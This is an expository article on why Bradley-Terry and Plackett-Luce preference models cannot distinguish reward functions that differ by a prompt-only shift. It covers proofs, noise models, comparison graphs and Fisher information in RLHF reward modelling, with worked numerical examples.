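# Reward functions that differ only by a shift: why Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce comparisons cannot tell them apart

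## Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of what the models write. Usually, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use the replies to fit a rule that scores every answer, then train the language model to write answers with high scores. Comparisons do not fully determine these scores, because the usual statistical models for such data, Bradley-Terry for pairs and Plackett-Luce for longer rankings, depend only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same question. If every answer to a question scored ten points higher, both statistical models would predict exactly the same choices, so further comparisons could not reveal the change.

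A *prompt* $x$ is the text a user sends to a language model, and an *answer* $y$ is a text the model might send back. A *reward function* $r(x, y)$ assigns a number to answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers to each prompt. A *preference dataset* is a list of triples $(x, y^+, y^-)$, where someone preferred answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ for prompt $x$.

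Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A person asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The resulting training triple contains only the prompt and the two answers in order of preference, so it doesn't show whether the better answer was excellent or merely less bad.

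### Why developers ask for comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual procedure into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on high-quality example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people to choose between them, and fit a reward function to the choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the model's average reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

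Training could in principle rely on the example answers alone, but good examples are expensive, and as Liu and colleagues point out, it is hard to write a single "correct" answer that captures politeness, tone or harmlessness. Most people find it much easier to choose between two drafts than to write the ideal one.

Developers could also ask for a score out of five. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on people's judgments of short video clips. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons easier. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports results for both methods on aesthetic judgments. When annotators scored items singly, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. When they compared pairs,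 their rankings were somewhat closer to the consensus, with rank correlations of 0.777 to 0.923, against 0.714 to 0.870 for single scores. That gain is modest, and the variation in scoring habits seems to me the stronger reason to use comparisons. One person's 3 may be another's 4, and asking which item is better makes that difference irrelevant. It also discards any information the scores contained about how good the pair was as a whole.

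Comparisons have their own drawbacks. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which studies language models as judges, finds that side-by-side judgment amplifies small differences of tone or style and can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

People also contradict themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but one would expect people to be more consistent when they see a larger difference. A rule that the answer with the higher reward always wins cannot describe such data, so a usable model has to give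 each choice a probability. The probability of choosing the higher-reward answer should be near one half when the rewards are close and near one when they are far apart.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model turns the reward of each answer $y_i$ into a positive strength, $S_i = e^{r(x,y_i)}$, and makes the chance of winning proportional to strength:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{S_1}{S_1 + S_2}$$

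The symbol $\succ$ means "is better than, in this person's choice". Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, derives the other common form by dividing top and bottom by the numerator:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at $z = 0$. The formula depends on the two rewards only through the *reward gap*, the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 1 means odds of $e$ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

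If one prompt has three answers, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, then A beats B with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. B beats C with the same probability because the reward gap is the same. A beats C with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$.

We can roughly estimate reward gaps from the repeated comparisons above. If a person prefers one side with probability $p$ and answers independently each time, the two replies agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If we crudely assume that all pairs in a group have the same gap, agreement of 73.9% corresponds to a gap of about 1.7, and agreement of 58.6% to a gap of about 0.9.

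### Rankings and the Plackett-Luce model

Sometimes people rank several answers at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step an answer's chance is its strength divided by the total strength of the answers still in play. For a ranking $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K$,

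$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With two answers, the Plackett-Luce product reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, because the last choice has only one option and its factor is 1.

In the example, the strengths of A, B and C are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. A comes first with probability 7.389/11.107 = 0.665. B then beats C with probability 0.731, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The rankings imply the same pair probabilities as direct comparisons. A ranks above B in three of the six possible orders (A, B, C; A, C, B; C, A, B), and their probabilities, 0.486, 0.179 and 0.066, add up to 0.731, the probability that A beats B in a direct comparison.

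### Where the formulas come from

The pair formula began in chess. Zermelo (1929; some historians date the paper to 1928), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, set out to rate players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo gave each player a positive strength $u$, set the probability that player $r$ beats player $s$ at $u_r/(u_r + u_s)$, and looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. He also noticed that multiplying every strength by the same factor changes no winning probability, and he fixed the sum of the strengths to remove this freedom. A reward is the logarithm of a strength, so multiplying every strength by the same factor adds the same constant to every reward.

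Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the formula independently in 1952. In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that when some options are removed, the probabilities of choosing the others keep the same proportions and scale up to sum to one. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that choice probabilities obey this axiom only if each option has a strength and is chosen with probability proportional to it, and that the strengths are unique up to a common factor. The Plackett-Luce ranking model also takes its name from Robin Plackett, who wrote *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975).

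Another derivation starts from noise. Suppose that a person who reads answer $y_i$ perceives a utility $u_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $r_i$ is the reward and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error, fresh for each answer, and then picks the answer with the higher perceived utility. Let the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail to the right, so that

$$P(u_i \le t) = \exp\!\big(-e^{r_i} e^{-t}\big)$$

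To find how often $u_1$ exceeds $u_2$, multiply the density of $u_1$ at each value $t$ by the probability that $u_2$ lies below $t$, and add up over all $t$:

$$P(u_1 > u_2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{r_1} e^{-t} \exp\!\big(-(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2})\, e^{-t}\big)\, dt = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) cites John Yellott's 1977 lemma that sorting any number of utilities with this same noise gives exactly the Plackett-Luce model of rankings.

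Hamilton and colleagues relate an argument from the 1960s for using Gumbel noise instead of the more familiar normal distribution. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution tends to the normal, which gives the rival model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. If the sensation is the largest of the stimuli, the Gumbel distribution is the typical limit. In practice, the two models usually fit data about equally well. Both depend only on the gap between rewards, because adding the same amount to both utilities leaves the higher one higher. This holds for any error distribution, provided that the errors do not themselves depend on the rewards.

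### Fitting the reward to the replies

A developer knows the choices and wants the rewards. The standard reward model is a language model with its final output layer replaced by a small component that produces a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer together. Training adjusts the network so that the choices in the preference dataset become as probable as possible. Equivalently, it minimises the average negative log-likelihood:

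$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y^+, y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset. When the reward model gives the preferred answer a much higher reward, $\sigma$ is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. When it ranks the pair the wrong way round, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap. For rankings, developers put the Plackett-Luce probability in place of $\sigma$.

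Suppose that 1,000 people compare A with B and 731 choose A. Write $d$ for the gap $r(A) - r(B)$. The average loss is

$$-0.731 \log \sigma(d) - 0.269 \log \sigma(-d)$$

and its slope with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - 0.731$. The slope is zero where $\sigma(d) = 0.731$, which is at $d = 1$. So the fit recovers the true gap between A and B. It recovers nothing else, because $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ appear in the loss only through $d$: rewards of 2 and 1 attain the minimum, and so do rewards of 0 and −1.

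*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. The simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the prompt and answer, shows why. The difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt is then the same weighted sum of the differences between their features. A feature that takes the same value for both answers, such as the length of the prompt, has a difference of zero, so the comparisons provide no information about its weight.

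### What no comparison can settle

Adding 10 to all three rewards in the example gives A, B and C rewards of 12, 11 and 10. This multiplies every strength by $e^{10}$, about 22,026, and the factor cancels from the top and bottom of each fraction.

| Outcome | Rewards 2, 1, 0 | Rewards 12, 11, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| A over C | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| B over C | 0.731 | 0.731 |
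| Ranking A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.486 |

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to recover it. It is not identifiable if two different values of it lead to the same probabilities for everything one could observe. A developer with only twenty comparisons of A and B will have a poor estimate of the gap between their rewards, and more comparisons will improve it. But no number of comparisons will reduce the uncertainty about the *level*, the absolute height of the rewards for a prompt.

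Lambert notes the simplest case, in which adding the same constant to every score leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. For example, adding 10 to the rewards for one prompt and subtracting 3 from those for the next changes none of the probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues call this a well-known under-specification of the Plackett-Luce family. A short proof shows that two reward functions give the same probabilities to all comparisons and rankings of answers to the same prompt exactly when they differ by a *prompt-only shift*, an amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt.

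## Checking whether two reward functions can be told apart

To find out whether comparisons could separate two reward functions $r$ and $r'$, subtract one from the other, answer by answer:

$$\Delta(x, y) = r'(x, y) - r(x, y)$$

If, for every prompt, $\Delta$ is the same for all answers, no comparison or ranking can tell the two functions apart, even if $\Delta$ changes from one prompt to the next. If $\Delta$ differs between two answers to the same prompt, enough comparisons of those two answers will tell the functions apart.

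### Doing the subtraction

Suppose one prompt has answers A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0 under $r$, and 12, 11 and 10 under $r'$. Another prompt has answers D and E, with rewards 0.5 and −0.5 under $r$, and −2.5 and −3.5 under $r'$. The difference $\Delta = r' - r$ is 10 for A, B and C, and −3 for D and E. It is constant within each prompt, so comparisons cannot tell the two functions apart. If E's reward under $r'$ were −3 instead, $\Delta$ would be −3 for D and −2.5 for E. The gap between D and E would then be 0.5 under $r'$ and 1 under $r$, so D would beat E 62.2% of the time under $r'$ and 73.1% under $r$.

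Other ways of comparing scores can mislead. In the original example, the two functions predict identical choices, but the correlation between their two sets of five rewards is only 0.65, which looks like partial disagreement.

Equal accuracy on a benchmark does not show that two reward functions differ only by a shift. Developers often test a reward model by counting how often it gives the higher reward to the answer that people preferred. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves this accuracy unchanged. It also doesn't change the choice in best-of-n selection, where a developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. But accuracy depends only on which reward is higher, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 have the same accuracy as rewards of 4, 2 and 0, even though comparisons can tell those apart.

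Nobody can check a neural reward model on every possible answer. If $\Delta$ differs between two answers to the same prompt, comparisons can tell the two reward functions apart. If $\Delta$ is constant on a sample of answers, we know only that comparisons within that sample can't, so it helps to include answers of different lengths, styles and quality.

Exact equality is also too strict a test. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored answers with three reward models on a different type of processor and at higher numerical precision, the new rewards correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher, but not perfectly. A bound on the change in pair probabilities gives a sensible tolerance. The logistic function is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so if the values of $\Delta$ for a prompt all lie within $\delta$ of one another, no pair probability for that prompt changes by more than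 $\delta/4$. With $\delta = 0.04$, the largest possible change is one percentage point, and detecting it would take roughly 10,000 comparisons of a single pair.

### A shift changes no probability

Rafailov and colleagues define two reward functions as equivalent if and only if they differ by a shift that depends only on the prompt, so that $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$ for some function $f$ (Definition 1).

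This is an equivalence relation, meaning that it sorts all reward functions into groups that do not overlap. That requires three properties:

- Every reward function is equivalent to itself, with $f(x) = 0$.
- If $r - r' = f$, then $r' - r = -f$, so the order of the two functions doesn't matter.
- If $r - r' = f$ and $r' - r'' = g$, then $r - r'' = f + g$, which also depends only on the prompt.

Each group is an *equivalence class*: a reward function together with everything that a prompt-only shift can turn it into.

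Lemma 1 of the same paper states that, under the Plackett-Luce model and hence under Bradley-Terry, two reward functions from the same class give the same preference distribution. (Lemma 2 extends this to the policies that reinforcement learning produces.) To prove Lemma 1, let $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$ and write out the probability of a ranking under $r'$:

$$P_{r'}(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k) + f(x)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j) + f(x)}}$$

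The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each term contains the factor $e^{f(x)}$. This factor is the same for every answer and can therefore move outside the sum:

$$= \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{f(x)}\, e^{r(x,y_k)}}{e^{f(x)} \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

It is also positive, so it cancels at every stage of the ranking:

$$= \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}} = P_r(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x)$$

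The proof would fail if $f$ depended on the answer, because the terms in the sum would then have different factors.

For the ranking A, B, C with a shift of 10, the strengths are $e^{12}$, $e^{11}$ and $e^{10}$, or about 162,755, 59,874 and 22,026. A wins the first stage with probability 162,755/244,655 = 0.665, and B wins the second with probability 59,874/81,901 = 0.731. Only C is then left, so the ranking has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. All three probabilities are the same as without the shift.

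### Nothing else goes unnoticed

Lemma 1 leaves open whether reward functions from different classes might also give the same probabilities. Under these models they cannot.

Suppose that $r$ and $r'$ give every ranking the same probability. Adding up the probabilities of all rankings that place $y_1$ above $y_2$ gives the Bradley-Terry probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, so the two functions also agree on every pair. Call this shared probability $p$. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so only one gap can produce $p$, and it is the log-odds:

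$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log \frac{p}{1-p} = r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2)$$

Rearranging this gives

$$r'(x,y_1) - r(x,y_1) = r'(x,y_2) - r(x,y_2)$$

The left and right sides are $\Delta(x, y_1)$ and $\Delta(x, y_2)$. Since they are equal for any two answers to the prompt, $\Delta$ has the same value for all answers. If we call this value $f(x)$, then $r'$ is $r$ plus $f(x)$, a shift that depends only on the prompt.

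The proof assumes that the probability of every pair is available. A real dataset covers only some pairs and may leave more undetermined.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) define ambiguity more generally in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a data source as a function that maps each reward function to the data the source would produce from it in unlimited quantity. Two reward functions are in the same class if they produce the same data. For Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce comparisons of answers to the same prompt, the lemma and its converse show that these classes are exactly those of Rafailov and colleagues. Readers with a different kind of data can work out its classes from the same definition.

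If a prompt has $n$ possible answers, comparisons can determine $n-1$ independent differences between their rewards, but not the rewards' overall level. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a statistical review, describes the model as identifiable up to an additive constant. That description fits a chess league, where all the players belong to one pool and share one constant. In language-model training, each prompt has its own pool of answers, so a thousand prompts have a thousand undetermined constants.

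Even when comparisons identify a reward function's class, they may not identify the parameters of the model that computes it. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can identify only the directions in parameter space that change reward differences. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on combining models to suit individual users, covers the case where the reward is a weighted sum of component rewards. In that case, two sets of weights give the same choice probabilities exactly when they give the same reward differences for the compared pairs. If those pairs differ in enough independent ways, only one set of weights fits. If two components always rise and fall together, comparisons can determine their combined effect but not how to divide it between them.

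### What rankings add

A ranking of four answers settles six pairs at once, so it provides more information per label than a single pair does. Statisticians measure this with *Fisher information*, which is larger when the probabilities of the possible replies change more when a reward changes slightly. Doubling the information per label halves the number of labels required for a given precision.

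Suppose the rewards of A and C are known to be 2 and 0, and a developer wants to estimate B's reward, which is 1. One comparison of A with B provides 0.197 units of Fisher information about B's reward, and one ranking of all three provides 0.333, about as much as 1.7 such comparisons.

Suppose the developer knows all the gaps between the rewards and wants to estimate their level. Moving all three rewards up or down by the same amount changes no probability, so neither the comparison nor the ranking provides any information about the level. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one answer to another, also notes that Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce identify the strengths of a fixed set of items only up to an additive shift.

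Asking people *how much* better one answer is doesn't determine the reward's level either. ResponseRank treats preference strength as a quantity that changes sign when the two answers swap places. This rules out adding a constant to the strengths, so they are exactly identifiable. But each strength is a difference between two utilities, so finding A's utility from its advantage over B requires knowing B's utility.

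### Changes that comparisons detect

Many changes to a reward function alter the choices it predicts. In the table, answer A has 50 words, B has 150 and C has 100, and the length bonus adds 0.01 per word.

| Change | New rewards for A, B, C | $\Delta$ for A, B, C | A over B | Ranking A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| Add 10 | 12, 11, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
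| Double | 4, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.881 | 0.763 |
| Length bonus | 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | 0.500 | 0.368 |

Doubling the rewards keeps the answers in the same order, but it raises the probability that A beats B from 0.731 to 0.881. A hundred comparisons of A and B would usually be enough to notice the difference, because the standard error of A's observed share of wins would be about 4.4 percentage points and the two predictions are 15 points apart.

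In the example, adding 10 changes the *level* of the rewards, while doubling changes their *scale*, the size of the gaps relative to the noise in people's choices. Under Bradley-Terry, comparisons determine the scale but not the level. Dividing all rewards by their standard deviation to make them easier to read therefore changes the preference probabilities they imply, unless the standard deviation is 1.

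A length bonus can change comparison probabilities even though it applies the same rule to every answer. Here it gives B one point more than A, which is enough to turn a clear preference into an even chance. If all answers to a prompt had the same length, the bonus would be a prompt-only shift for that prompt and would not change the probabilities.

### How the noise model affects what comparisons reveal

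The converse required only that the probability of a choice be a known, strictly increasing function of the reward gap. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write pair models in the general form $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = F\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$ in *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic function for $F$, and Thurstone's model uses the cumulative normal curve (*probit*). The proof works for both, so a reward function has the same equivalence class under either model, provided that the spread of the noise is fixed.

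The two models make slightly different predictions. Suppose that A beats B, and B beats C, exactly 73.1% of the time. Bradley-Terry then predicts that A beats C 88.1% of the time, while Thurstone's model with equal noise on every answer predicts 89.1%. Separating these predictions by two standard errors would take about 4,000 comparisons of A with C. This is consistent with the remark in *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) that the choice between logit and probit makes very little practical difference. But *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) notes that two models of this broad family can differ significantly in how well their parameters can be estimated. So the noise curve can affect how much data a developer needs even when it doesn't affect what the developer could learn from unlimited data.

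#### Unknown amounts of noise

Suppose now that the amount of noise is unknown. The usual way to express this is with a *temperature* $\tau$, which divides the gap:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C with a temperature of 2 give the same probabilities as rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with a temperature of 1. Multiplying the rewards and the temperature by the same positive number leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the scale of the rewards unless the temperature is fixed. They can still determine the ratios between reward gaps for the same prompt. In both versions, the gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B.

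Skalse and colleagues hold the temperature fixed. *The Missing Coefficients* requires the weights on the component rewards to be non-negative and add up to one. The temperature can then be identified too, provided the compared pairs vary enough to identify the weights. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) lets the temperature vary and calls two models of a person's priorities indistinguishable if they predict the same responses up to a change in temperature.

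Standard reward-model training sets $\tau = 1$, which measures reward in units of noise. The gap between two answers' rewards therefore depends on both their difference in quality and how noisy the annotators' choices were. A gap of 0.2 might mean that the answers are nearly equal, or that one is clearly better but the annotators were careless, and we can't tell which from the fitted reward model.

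If carelessness varies from prompt to prompt, each prompt needs its own temperature, and comparisons cannot determine whether a gap on one prompt is larger than a gap on another. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that a free scale for each prompt is not identifiable from scores alone, but also describes an exception. Suppose the model includes *margins*, known amounts by which one answer should beat another, and someone has compared A with B, B with C, and A with C. The reward gaps cancel around this loop, since the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C equals the gap from A to C. If the margins do not cancel, the amount left over determines the scale, and therefore the gaps, but still not the level.

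#### Choices without noise

With unlimited data, perfectly consistent annotators reveal less about a reward than inconsistent ones. If people always choose the answer with the higher reward, A beats B every time, whether the gap is 0.1 or 100. Any change to the rewards that keeps the answers to each prompt in the same order therefore leaves the choices unchanged. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same choices as 100, 1 and 0.5.

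Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks with many steps, where people compare whole sequences of actions. Comparisons with logistic noise are less ambiguous than noiseless ones because the frequency of mistakes indicates how close the two options are. They stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. If an annotator's mistakes didn't depend on the gap between the options, their frequency would not provide this information.

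This loss of information is sometimes useful. Pan and colleagues train neural networks on routing and scheduling problems, where a computer can measure the length of each route exactly. As a network improves, the differences between its solutions become very small and ordinary reinforcement learning slows down, so the researchers replace the measured rewards with noiseless comparisons. Multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change these labels, so a tiny improvement counts as a win, like a large one.

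#### Noise that the model learns

People may agree about one answer and disagree about another. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain, a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap. A Gaussian reward model gives each answer both an average reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, so that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s(x,y_1)^2 + s(x,y_2)^2}}\right)$$

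where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Fang and colleagues prove that two changes leave these probabilities untouched: adding a constant to every average reward, and multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number. With averages of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, the better answer wins 76.0% of the time. With averages of 4 and 2 and standard deviations of 2, it also wins 76.0% of the time. Since people compare answers only within a prompt, both the constant and the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt.

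Comparisons can leave more than the shift and the joint scaling undetermined. For example, three answers to one prompt have three averages and three standard deviations. Fixing the shift and the joint scaling leaves four unknowns, but there are only three pair probabilities to determine them. If all the averages are equal, every probability is one half, whatever the standard deviations are. A developer therefore has reason to be cautious about reading the learned standard deviation as a measure of disagreement. Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by adding coarse quality labels for individual answers.

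These results depend on the assumed shape of the noise. In the derivation of Bradley-Terry from noise, a person perceives a utility for each answer and picks the higher one. Any stretch or shift of the whole utility axis that preserves order would leave every choice unchanged, but the assumed noise shape rules out most such changes. Gumbel noise with a fixed spread keeps its shape only under a shift, so only the shift remains free. Gaussian noise with an adjustable spread also keeps its shape when the axis stretches evenly, so the scale is free too. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the quality of each answer as a continuous random score whose distribution the model learns. Bradley-Terry is the special case where that distribution is a Gumbel with a fixed shape. To make training practical, the paper replaces the continuous scores with a finite set of ratings.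 Pair choices alone would then reveal even less about what a particular rating means, so the method adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie the ratings to quality.

If the noise can differ freely from one pair to the next, comparisons may reveal nothing about the reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a person's choice as depending on the reward gap, how much attention the person pays to it, and a default tendency to favour one of the answers. The log-odds for a pair are then $\beta_{12}(r_1 - r_2) + \eta_{12}$, where $\beta_{12}$ is the attention and $\eta_{12}$ the default. If A beats B 73.1% of the time, the log-odds are 1. This fits a reward gap of 1 in favour of A with full attention ($\beta = 1$) and no default, but also a gap of 1 in favour of B with the same attention and a default of 2 towards A, perhaps because A sounds more confident. With a free default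 for every pair, any reward function can fit the data. If the defaults are zero but attention remains free, the order of the rewards must match the majority choices, but the comparisons don't determine the sizes of the gaps. More comparisons of the same kind or a larger reward model would not help. A developer who suspects such defaults needs separate evidence about them, for example from an experiment that varies how confident an answer sounds while keeping its content the same.

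## Checking what a given set of comparisons leaves open

Comparisons always leave at least one constant undetermined for each prompt, the overall level of its rewards. A dataset leaves more undetermined if its comparisons don't link all the answers to that prompt, directly or through other answers.

### Which answers the comparisons link

The *comparison graph* for a prompt has a point for each answer and a line between any two answers that someone has compared. Two answers are in the same *connected component* if a path of lines joins them. An answer that nobody has compared with any other is its own component.

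Suppose a prompt has four answers, and people have compared only A with B and C with D. The table gives three reward functions and the choices they predict.

| Rewards for A, B, C, D | A over B | C over D | C over A | C over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| 1, 0, 6, 5 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| 1, 0, −4, −5 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.007 | 0.018 |

All three reward functions fit any set of replies about the two compared pairs equally well, but they rank A and C differently. The second row adds 0 to the first row's rewards for A and B, and 5 to those for C and D. This is not a prompt-only shift, so comparing A with C could detect it, but comparing A with B and C with D cannot.

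In any graph, the probability of the replies depends only on reward gaps within components, so adding a separate constant to each component does not change it. Unlimited comparisons determine the gap along every line, and adding these gaps along a path gives the gap between any two answers in the same component. For a prompt with $m$ answers and $k$ components, the data can therefore determine $m-k$ independent gaps, leaving $k$ free constants. One of these constants is the prompt's level, and the other $k-1$ are reward gaps between components, which a developer could learn by asking about more pairs.

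In the example, having people also compare B with C is enough to tell which row is right. If C wins 73.1% of the time, it is the first row, and if C wins 99.8% of the time, it is the second. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) states that without such a link, no amount of data can settle the order of two items from different groups.

Linking the answers takes fewer rankings than pairwise comparisons. One ranking of all four answers joins them into a single component, because its Plackett-Luce probability depends on the gaps between all four rewards.

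### Counting the free constants

A developer can find the components with a graph search. The Fisher information also gives the number of components, and it shows which links are weak. For several rewards, it is a matrix with one row and one column per answer. If people compare answers $i$ and $j$ a total of $n_{ij}$ times, and $i$ wins with probability $p_{ij}$, the entry for that pair is $-n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$. Each diagonal entry is chosen so that its row sums to zero. This matrix is a weighted *graph Laplacian*. Bong and Rinaldo use the same matrix divided by the total number of comparisons.

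Let $v$ be a list of changes to the rewards, one for each answer. The information about a change in that direction is

$$v^\top \mathcal{I}\, v = \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\, p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if $v_i = v_j$ for every compared pair, which makes $v$ constant on each component. The matrix therefore has exactly one zero eigenvalue for each component. Each eigenvalue measures the information along one of the matrix's independent directions.

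With 100 comparisons of A with B and 100 of C with D, and a gap of 1 in each pair, every comparison contributes 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. The matrix is

$$\mathcal{I} = 19.7 \times \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 39.3 and 39.3. The two zeros mean that the comparisons leave two constants undetermined. If we add 100 comparisons of B with C, and C's reward is 1 higher than B's, the eigenvalues become 0, 11.5, 39.3 and 67.1. The remaining zero corresponds to adding the same constant to all four rewards.

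If C leads B by 6, again only one eigenvalue is zero, but the next is about 0.25. The gap between them is identifiable but poorly estimated, with an approximate standard error of 2.0, compared with 0.23 when C leads by 1. Comparing a good answer with a terrible one gives little information about the size of the gap because almost every comparison has the same result.

The choice of pairs also affects how precisely reward gaps can be estimated. Suppose the four answers are about equally good and a developer can collect 300 comparisons. With 100 comparisons for each of the pairs A–B, B–C and C–D, the standard error for the gap between A and D is about 0.35. With 50 for each of the six possible pairs, it falls to 0.20.

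### When no finite estimate exists

Even with a connected graph, a set of replies may have no best-fitting finite rewards. Suppose ten people compare B with C and all choose C. If C's reward exceeds B's by $d$, the log-likelihood of their replies is $10 \log \sigma(d)$, which is −3.13 at $d=1$, −0.07 at $d=5$ and −0.0005 at $d=10$. It keeps rising towards zero but never reaches it. Raising the rewards of C and D together increases $d$ without changing the fit to the other two pairs, so the log-likelihood of the full set of replies keeps rising too.

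*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) restates the condition that rules this out, which Lester Ford Jr. published in 1957. For every way of splitting the answers into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Equivalently, if you draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, you can follow arrows from any answer to any other. Graph theorists call such a graph *strongly connected*. Bong and Rinaldo credit Zermelo and Ford with proving that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a unique finite estimate.

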